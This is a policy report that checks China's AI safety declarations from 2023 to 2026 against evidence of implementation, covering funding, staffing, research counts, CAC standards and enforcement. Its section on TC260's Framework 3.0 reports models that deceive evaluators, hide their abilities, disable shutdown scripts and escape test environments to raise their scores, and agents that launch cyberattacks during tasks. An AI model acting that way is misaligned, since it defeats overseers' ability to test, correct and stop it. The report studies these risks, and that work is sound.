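# Checking China's AI Safety Commitments Against Evidence of Implementation

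## What has China promised on AI safety, and how much does a promise show?

China and the United States build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence systems. Since October 2023, Chinese leaders, ministries and companies have made many public statements about keeping such systems safe. Some deal with frontier AI risks, which are severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, or a loss of human control. Others deal with deepfakes, personal data or political content.

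A stated commitment is a public declaration, plan or pledge by a government or company about what it will do, whether or not anything enforces it. Implementation evidence is an observable sign that the commitment is being carried out, such as money, staff, standards, enforcement, tests run or results published. Observers can mistake a declaration for action, or they can conclude that nothing is happening because little is visible from abroad. The second mistake matters because leaders in both Washington and Beijing will assume a reckless race if they have no information about the other side's testing, warns Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

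### The declarations, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, in a speech to the third Belt and Road Forum (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The English text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) calls for a testing system based on levels of risk and asks "R&D entities" to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It introduces the whole list of proposals as things China "would like to suggest," so none of it is binding. The initiative also has purposes other than safety. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, an implicit complaint about American export controls, and it calls for a larger voice for developing countries.

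A few weeks later, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. China and 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration on risks from frontier AI there. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the signatories took on no new requirements.

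The third statement concerns domestic policy. In July 2024, the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party held its Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place about once every five years and sets economic and social policy. Its published decision calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." Such a decision sets priorities for officials but isn't a law, and developers have no new duties until a ministry writes them.

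On July 26, 2025, the Chinese government announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Like the Initiative, it is a set of proposals to other countries, and no one is accountable for failing to carry them out.

Xi spoke about AI safety at least twice in 2026. In July, opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he made four proposals, including one to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. On September 24 he told President Donald Trump at the White House that the two countries should maintain human control over AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed during the visit to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Outsiders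 can check whether they do both.

On November 16, 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global governance by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative, according to a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*. The post adds that some may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown.

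None of these texts gives regulators power over developers or sets penalties. China does have binding rules on AI, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI services. Those rules have a different history from the declarations, and the word that connects the two is ambiguous.

### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security," and Chinese officials use it for anything from a model that escapes its operators' control to a chatbot that discusses the wrong political topic. Sheehan translates it as "safety/security" when the context is ambiguous. He notes that senior leaders repeated for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable," and the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control. The CAC's first regulations on algorithms and deepfakes also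 required "safety/security evaluations," but these were meant to stop politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' rights. Counting every *anquan* evaluation as a test for catastrophic risk would therefore badly overestimate China's activity in that area.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, raised this objection in 2025 against Western writers who saw Chinese and foreign views converging. He relies mainly on CAC standards for generative AI, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly, and guard against 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values," such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat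 to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchanges. Two gave a stock answer about government policy, and the third, Alibaba's Qwen3, named some programs but steered him toward official ones.

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that further supports this reading. It names six kinds of AI risk, and Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that a threat to the political regime is among them. Chen puts that threat first. Channing Lee, writing for the American think tank SCSP (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes the essay's opening worry as hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare."

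Colville's evidence establishes that the state has put political control into working standards and that companies comply. But it can't establish that officials mean political control every time they write *anquan*, because the word's meaning depends on the document it appears in. So each declaration, and later each budget or standard, needs to be read separately to see which risk it is about.

### Rank and position: the Third Plenum clause

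Two features of a Chinese policy document help with that reading, namely who issued it and where in it the clause stands.

The rank of whoever makes a promise matters because it determines who has to pay attention. The call to keep AI "always under human control" first appeared in September 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Sheehan classes this as soft law from a single ministry, which may not have reflected the leadership's views. Two years later Xi, the head of the party, put nearly the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative.

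The Third Plenum decision is an even better guide to domestic policy, and Sheehan's 2024 article draws a lot from one of its clauses, starting with the translation. In the party's official English version, China is to "institute oversight systems." Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system," which sounds much more like a call for a regulator.

Sheehan then considers the clause's placement in a large section on national security risks, within a subsection on public security governance that also covers disaster prevention and relief. The clause follows items on food and drug safety and on biosecurity, and comes directly after a line on strengthening cybersecurity. He infers that the drafters had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He is confident that they did not mean the political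 content of generative AI, because they dealt with that briefly in a separate section. Colville's objection therefore fails for this document, even though it holds for the CAC's standards.

The official commentaries muddied the picture. An explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, and did not mention frontier risks explicitly. A later op-ed in the *People's Daily* did, with a call for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of large general-purpose models. Sheehan concluded that the text alone could not show which risks the leadership meant or what it would do about them. He proposed watching for new or stronger institutions instead. (In February 2025 Chinese organizations launched one candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA.)

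Inferring a phrase's meaning from its place in a list works better for ruling out meanings than for choosing among the rest. For instance, the neighboring line on cybersecurity would fit a concern about hackers attacking AI systems just as well as a concern about AI systems escaping control. The method also assumes that the drafters ordered the list carefully, which is a fair assumption for a plenum decision but a weaker one for a journal essay.

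Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* warns about human survival in one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about risks that cross borders. Deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons come first. The essay calls for red lines and for AI to stay under human control, but it sets out no program for dealing with the threat to human survival. It advises countries to begin practical cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

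Scientists' warnings should be considered separately from government commitments, because even senior scientists do not speak for the state. Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone much further than any ministry. Wen Gao, who directs a major AI lab and once briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that a self-improving general AI would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that raised the possibility of human extinction and asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a request that goes well beyond anything in the Chinese declarations listed above.

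The warnings can influence policy. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan thinks they often have more influence there than their American counterparts do. Lan Xue, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. But Lee judges that the people in China who work on frontier risk have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. A scientist's statement is therefore much better evidence of what officials have heard than of what they have decided.

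### Human control without a slowdown

Official Chinese statements from September 2026 can be checked for consistency. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). On September 24 Xi spoke in Washington about human control of AI.

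Guo's answer is probably not a better guide to China's position than Xi's words, because Guo was responding to more than a call for a slowdown. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that Amodei's essay also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world and urged continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Any foreign ministry would have objected to such an essay, whatever its government thought about the pace of research. Outside the ministry, the reaction was milder. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found skepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy specialists, much as in the United States.

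A government can also want people to keep control of AI and want AI quickly without contradicting itself. Lee argues that the Chinese debate is about control versus speed, while the American debate is about safety versus speed. The security ministry and the CAC favor control of information and social order, while the planning and industry ministries push for adoption. The State Council wants use of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but the safety declarations contain no such numerical targets. Xi's phrase also leaves open Lee's question, "whose control?" Human control can mean that operators are able to shut a model down, or that the party commands what it produces.

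### What a signature is worth

Even a clear declaration would be weak evidence, because declarations are easy to make. Chinese officials have often worried that other countries would write the rules for AI without them. Sheehan observes that signing the Bletchley Declaration kept China in the international discussions whether or not its leaders shared the declaration's concerns. A government would have signed whether it cared about frontier risks or only about taking part.

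Signing a declaration is weak evidence of commitment if uncommitted governments sign almost as often as committed ones. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a government is committed, meaning it will spend its own resources on reducing frontier risks. Suppose also that committed governments sign declarations 95% of the time and uncommitted ones 80% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Out of 100 such governments, 40 would be committed and 38 of those would sign, while 60 would be uncommitted and 48 of those would sign. Committed governments would therefore account for 38 of the 86 signatures, or about 44%, so a signature should raise the observer's estimate by only about four percentage points.

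Now suppose that half of committed governments fund a body to test models for dangerous capabilities, but only 5% of the others do. Then 20 committed governments and 3 uncommitted ones have a testing body, so seeing one raises the probability that a government is committed from 40% to about 87%.

| What the observer sees | Chance if committed | Chance if not committed | Belief afterward (from 40%) |
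|---|---|---|---|
| A signature | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| A refusal to sign | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| A funded testing body | 50% | 5% | 87% |
| No funded testing body | 50% | 95% | 26% |
| No visible body, when outsiders would notice only half of them | 75% | 97.5% | 34% |

A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature, because a country that stays away passes up something it could have had without giving anything up in return. The last row shows how someone could dismiss China too quickly. If outsiders would notice only half of the testing bodies that exist, failing to see one should lower the belief to about 34%, not 26%. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard people have looked and how much of a secretive system they can see.

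Repeated signatures add less evidence than they seem to, because they aren't independent. A government that signs the first declaration to keep its seat will sign the next four for the same reason. Five independent signatures, each with the same small effect, would raise the belief from 40% to about 61%, so the actual increase should be smaller.

### Why words still inform

Sheehan's July 2026 article contains the best reply to all this. He accepts that American officials can't take Chinese officials at their word when the latter say they treat some risk "very seriously" and are testing for it. But he argues that a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought about the risk and worked on guardrails. The listener gains confidence in the other side's understanding, which Sheehan separates from trust in its intentions. He adds that understanding doesn't guarantee action,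 and that the listener must also look hard at the other side's interests.

In the table's terms, a detailed account of how a ministry tests models for help with pathogens is much harder to fake than a signature, so it should change an observer's view more. But such conversations are private, which makes them difficult for outsiders to assess. After meeting Xi again in November 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails," but jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

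Officials also learn from public statements what they may work on, and observers learn what to look for. Within weeks of Xi's 2023 speech, Gao Lin, a CAC official, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. Observers can check whether later standards covered frontier risks.

### Five checks, and who does the checking

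Four checks apply to the state: funding, staffing, standards and enforcement. Funding shows whether anyone has paid for research or testing on frontier risks, and how much. Staffing shows whether people are employed to do that work, since an institution can have a name and a website but no staff. Standards show what developers are expected to test for and whether the tests are compulsory. The CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework, for example, recognizes loss of control, but a framework can name a risk without requiring anyone to measure it. Enforcement, the hardest of the four to fake, means that a regulator has refused or withdrawn a product, or imposed a fine, because of the risk in question.

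The fifth check is developers' conduct, which covers the tests they run, the results they publish, and any release they delay or change as a result. It is separate from the others because companies can do more than the state requires or less than they have pledged. The ambiguity of *anquan* can still mislead readers on all five checks. A large budget or a strict inspection counts toward frontier safety only if it is aimed at frontier risks.

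Much of the English-language evidence for these checks comes from two organizations. One is Carnegie, a Washington think tank whose China AI Initiative, co-directed by Sheehan, works from Chinese-language documents, fieldwork and data. Its analysts are good at explaining what a text meant to the people who drafted it. They also have views of their own and professional ties to the people they study. Sheehan argues openly for dialogue with Beijing, and Colville notes that two scientists who contributed to the CAC's standards had written a paper with Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer.

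Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports compile policy documents, standards, research papers, experts' statements and company practices, and are the fullest running record in English. Concordia also takes part in the field it reports on. It convenes safety forums and has written a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated lab whose work the reports cover. This gives it access that a foreign think tank would struggle to get, but also a reason to present Chinese safety work favorably and to soften criticism of the institutions it needs. A reader of Chinese can check most of the documents and papers it cites, but its judgments about their overall significance deserve more caution.

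## Have funding, staff and research followed the declarations?

CnAISDA's founders presented it in February 2025 as China's version of an AI safety institute, so it is the natural place to start looking for funding and staff. Britain and the United States had announced the first such institutes in November 2023, as government bodies that would test advanced models for dangerous abilities. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines what China had set up, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

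### CnAISDA has members but no payroll

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its Chinese name includes the word "network." Tsinghua University is the hub and provides the address and phone number. The other members include government-backed research centers, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and two institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had previously played little part in international debates on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or represent the interests of industrial development.

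CnAISDA's members are prominent, but each of them has another job. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, speaks for the association in public. Andrew Yao gives it scientific standing, and Lan Xue advises the State Council. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction, and he directs a separate Beijing institute that appears to evaluate Chinese models. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget for CnAISDA. They put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100.

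Most of CnAISDA's activity is aimed at an international audience. Its website was only in English, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. The document presented at its launch urged countries to invest more in safety research and to set warning thresholds for AI that could threaten human existence, but none of the document's six proposals specifies an amount of money. In July 2025 the association hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

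In October 2025, the same three researchers reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, although an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it. They described it as more of an engagement platform than the supervision system the Third Plenum had called for. As of December 2026, their report remains the latest public finding on CnAISDA's resources, and there is no public figure for its staff or budget. It could therefore have hired people since the article appeared without outsiders knowing.

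Singer and colleagues think Beijing probably backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions, so its launch is only slightly better evidence of implementation than a signed declaration. Its structure as a coalition shouldn't count against China, though, since Canada, France and India also chose that structure.

Months before CnAISDA's launch, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) described work at Shanghai AI Lab, now a member, that resembled a safety institute's. This work included SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers biological, chemical and cyber risks. Two other members, CAICT and the Beijing Academy, also run evaluations. Some of the members' evaluations check whether a model will help make dangerous chemicals, and others check for text that harms China's image. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is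 sometimes unclear.

In spring 2026 a new AI safety working group also began meeting at TC260, the standards committee under the CAC. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab chairs the group and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its vice-chairs. Both men are among CnAISDA's leaders, but they do this domestic work outside it. A staff count will therefore miss them if it covers only a CnAISDA payroll, and will count them twice if it adds CnAISDA to Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT.

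### What a count of papers measures

Research output is easier to count than staff, and it has grown quickly. The table compares figures from the May 2024 and July 2026 editions of Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China*. The 2026 figures are taken from EconoTimes' report on that edition, *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key research groups |
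|---|---|---|
| Spring to autumn 2023 (average) | 6 | 13, under a looser definition |
| Late 2023 to spring 2024 (average) | nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | no figure reported |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28, of which 20 are at universities |

For the 2024 report, Concordia collected papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It kept only those on frontier models, which mostly meant large models and AI models for scientific research, so it excluded safety papers that experimented on small models. Concordia then looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers who guide a project usually appear. It called a group "key" if at least one of its researchers was among those names on three or more papers.

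The number of groups depends heavily on this rule. It fell from 13 to 11 between October 2023 and May 2024, even though monthly output more than doubled, because Concordia made the rule stricter. Concordia removed five groups with too few relevant papers, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. EconoTimes doesn't give the rules behind the 2026 count, so part of the rise from 11 to 28 could come from a change in definition. Even under an unchanged rule, the count would exaggerate the growth in the number of groups doing this work, because more groups pass a fixed threshold of three papers when they all publish more.

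The monthly totals aren't strictly comparable either. The 2024 figure is a six-month average, whereas the later two appear to be for single months, and researchers tend to release preprints around conference deadlines. Chance alone would often move a monthly count of 36 by about six papers in either direction, so a rise to 57 is probably real growth, but the exact rate is very uncertain. The counts also aren't compared with China's total AI research output. If that grew just as fast, safety's share of it did not increase.

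Concordia tried to gauge quality in 2024 by checking whether each group's senior researchers had best-paper awards or nominations, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. Eight of the 11 groups had at least one such researcher. But these measures reflect a researcher's past career and are weak evidence of the quality of a particular safety paper. Concordia itself calls them incomplete and lagging.

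The papers also vary in subject. Some test models for power-seeking or willingness to help with chemical and biological misuse. Others deal with watermarks and deepfake detection, and one benchmark, FLAMES, scores models partly on Chinese values such as harmony. Some of the ambiguity of *anquan* is therefore still present even in a dataset built around frontier risks.

A paper count also doesn't measure spending. A paper by a professor and two students using borrowed computing time counts as much as one from a large laboratory. Some of the work in the 2024 count wasn't Chinese-funded, or wasn't done in China. One of the 11 key groups belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, and Concordia left ByteDance off its map of Chinese cities because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one in ten of the papers in the 2026 edition,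 so public money does reach the field, but the amount is unknown.

To find out whether the research affects the models people use, an observer would have to trace a method from a paper into a developer's training or testing. This is hard to do with research from the university groups, which make up most of the list and seldom decide how commercial models are trained or released.

### There is no figure for safety funding

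No public total exists for what either the Chinese government or Chinese companies spend on frontier AI safety research. People outside the companies therefore can't tell how far they are from spending a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the share Yao and Xue called for in 2023.

Charitable giving is better documented. According to EconoTimes, Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the research firm Yishan Data estimated that Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, more than three-quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but the estimate does not separate AI safety from other research.

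Nick Corvino, a visiting researcher at Carnegie, argued in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on October 5, 2026, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money." According to EconoTimes, he attributes this to limited philanthropy, a shortage of established full-time jobs, and nonprofit rules that favor work inside established institutions. Commercial safety firms can survive outside those institutions, but only if customers will pay. Corvino's account is plausible, but it can't be checked against funding data because no figure exists for what independent groups receive.

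Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign nonprofit may carry out or finance activities in the country only if it registers an office there or files temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Money for temporary activities must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. A researcher without institutional backing will probably struggle to find a partner. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

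A shortage of independent money makes outside scrutiny harder, since researchers who depend on the state or on developers have reasons to be careful about criticizing either. The shortage is weaker evidence about the state's commitment, because ministries can pay universities and state laboratories for safety work without listing it separately.

### Two departments at ByteDance

Outsiders know little about how many people Chinese companies employ on safety. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) roughly estimate that the main companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on harm reduction and alignment (making a model act as people intend). The two run a safety community in China whose courses attract lab employees, and they report from conversations with staff that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities instead. They are also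 seeking donations to place their own people inside the labs, and a shortage of safety staff strengthens their case for funding.

Two news reports from 2026 about a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, deserve very different weight as evidence.

In August TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that ByteDance had formed a top-level department for "AI data and safety," at the same rank as Seed, its AI research lab, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, had previously overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a global data team from 2023, and its reported work is finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. Cleaning data can reduce frontier risks, for example if it removes instructions for making pathogens, but TechNode did not mention any such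 work. Including this department in a count of safety staff would mostly add people who prepare data.

Model-Alignment & Preparedness, the department Seed set up in October, is better evidence because its remit names frontier risks. Its job is to prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to keep AI agents within safety and authorization limits, according to an internal email reported in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). On October 14 Seed advertised for 10 researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. It promised them computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The department's fairly specific plans include safety training at every stage of a model's development,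 automated attack and defense between models, and systems to monitor, block and trace unforeseen risks, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) ("ByteDance Seed Sets Up New AGI Safety Department, Recruits 10 Researchers Worldwide").

Part of the department already existed. ByteDance's Responsible AI team and some members of its Chat team were to move into it, according to Yang's (杨, 2026) *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* ("ByteDance Seed Sets Up Safety and Alignment Department, Focusing on Agent Safety and Frontier Risks"). Concordia had included the Responsible AI team in its list of 11 key groups in 2024, so those researchers were doing safety work long before the announcement. The new capacity is the 10 posts, once they are filled, and whatever time the former Chat staff now spend on safety.

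If CMLKevin and Sun are roughly right, ten hires would still be a large addition by Chinese standards, matching or exceeding a typical company's entire alignment staff. But their estimate may be too low, because Yang notes that Chinese labs had mostly placed safety and alignment work within company-wide compliance systems, where someone counting alignment researchers could easily overlook it. The state-backed newspaper The Paper reports that Seed is the first frontier lab in China to give the work its own department.

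The reporting line may matter more than the number of posts. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. This arrangement puts the safety staff close to the people who train the models, but none of the published descriptions includes authority for the safety staff to delay a release.

Seed's stated reason for the investment is largely commercial. It says that safety and alignment now determine whether models can be deployed at scale. That is a lasting reason to fund work on keeping agents within their instructions, but a weaker one to test for help with biological weapons, which few customers would notice. The company has published no budget for the department, so outsiders can't check the promise of computing power. Seed's promise to seek independent testing will be easier to check, because an outside evaluator can publish its name and results.

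## Do China's standards, rules and enforcement cover the risks that its declarations name?

ByteDance set up Seed's new safety department voluntarily and is free to close it. Official documents, which range from advice to enforceable rules, determine what Chinese developers must do.

### From advice to penalties

| Instrument | Who issues it | Must developers comply? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
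| Governance framework | TC260, guided by the CAC | No | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Recommended national standard | TC260 drafts it, the Standardization Administration publishes it | Not formally, but regulators may expect it | Security requirements for generative AI (2025) |
| Mandatory national standard | The same bodies | Yes | Labeling method for AI content (2025) |
| Departmental rule | The CAC, usually with other ministries | Yes | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) |
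| Law | The national legislature or its standing committee | Only where it sets duties | Cybersecurity Law |
| Penalty | The CAC, its local offices or another regulator | | Removal of a service, or a fine |

The CAC often issues a broad binding rule first, and TC260 then writes a standard setting out how companies can comply, so a binding rule doesn't have to start out as advice.

A higher-ranking legal text does not always contain stricter requirements. In October 2025 the legislature's standing committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Under this article, the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China points out that it gives developers no new obligations.

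### How the CAC registers and tests AI services

Before chatbots became popular, the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms set up a compulsory registry, according to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment. Parts of those rules, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy," were too vague to enforce. But the rules gave officials practice in dealing with AI companies and showed them which information was worth asking for.

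In April 2023 the CAC proposed rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no one could do. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final Interim Measures of July 2023 were much milder.

Under those measures, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service and file with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public. The company does most of the testing itself, using the bank of at least 2,000 questions that Colville described. In TC260's 2024 version of the requirements, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company submits its evaluation datasets and lists of blocked keywords with its application. Specialized CAC teams also run audits that focus strongly on politically sensitive questions.

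The current national standards date from April 2025 and took effect that November. They are officially "recommended," but AI Safety in China describes them as requirements in practice, because companies need the paperwork to register. They cover 31 risks in five categories: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to certain fields. Among other requirements, developers must fine-tune a model on at least 200 data points for each risk.

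An early preparatory document for the standards mentioned the frontier risks of deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters dropped the passage before publishing the draft national standard and did not restore it in the final version, which companies have to follow. They may have thought that the tests were too immature or the burden on companies too great.

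The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Carnegie history treats the increase as a sign that officials are confident they can control what models produce. But the measures came out only in July 2023, so the first figure covers less than half a year, and the rate of registration rose less than the totals suggest. The number of approvals also can't show how demanding the test is without the number of refusals.

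The system also has a gap in when it applies. Chinese rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models, according to a 2025 article in *Science* by Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. A developer can therefore train a powerful model, use it internally and publish its weights (the trained parameters that let anyone run it) without going through the CAC's test. But the government may introduce a graded system for open-weight models, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

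### Labeling: a risk that reached enforcement

The labeling of AI-generated content shows that the state can turn a concern it cares about into detailed, binding rules. A regulation on deepfakes that took effect in January 2023 required labels. Regulators adopted more detailed measures in March 2025, which took effect that September along with a mandatory national standard on how to apply the labels. Providers must add a visible notice that content is AI-generated and put a hidden label in the file's metadata.

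Enforcement had begun before then. In April 2025 the CAC launched a campaign against AI misuse, including unregistered services, face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, and missing labels. In June it announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. These totals combine all the offenses, so we can't tell from them how many cases involved labels. They do show that the CAC goes beyond warnings and acts against products and accounts.

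China took 32 months to get from its first labeling duty to the detailed one, even though labeling has two advantages that rules on frontier risks lack. It helps control information, which is the CAC's oldest concern, and it is easy to check. An inspector can see whether a video carries a notice, but finding out whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen takes specialists and careful experiments.

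### Three frameworks, and still no duty

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the text that comes closest to the leaders' declarations on frontier risk. TC260 has issued a version every September since 2024, during the CAC's national cybersecurity week.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) set out principles and sorted risks into those within the technology, those from its use, and indirect effects on society. It mentioned that AI could help people learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons and, as an extreme case, that AI might develop self-awareness and escape human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens this version to a declaration and its successor to an instruction manual.

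Version 2.0 (2025) paired many risks with technical countermeasures. It recommended removing sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training sets to keep weapons knowledge out of models. To guard against loss of control, it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, with humans keeping the final decision. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) credits Version 2.0 with the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, but finds its remedy unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread.

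TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, after drafting it under CAC guidance with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* Released"). It is the most specific of the three versions about models that act against their operators' wishes. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real external systems to get better scores. It also covers AI agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task, and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The preface says that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its progress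 outruns human control.

However, the document's section on principles calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). On catastrophic risks, the document promises only to "actively study" common guidelines, which is much weaker than asking developers to test for such risks.

None of the three versions is binding, and as of December 2026 none of their passages on weapons or loss of control has become a testing requirement. The most likely route to such a requirement is a standard for grading AI risks. Version 2.0 introduced grades based on a system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale, and ten days later TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the 2026 priorities that TC260 published in April include grading, agent safety and guardrails. The list doesn't name biological weapons or loss of control.

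Other recent documents have a similar gap. A week after releasing version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, with four severity levels and procedures for reporting serious incidents to regulators. The guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but don't cover loss of control or other dangerous misuse. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the benchmark's categories.

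Officials may not have decided how much these risks matter. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that the government had raised AI safety as an issue but hadn't made up its mind. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

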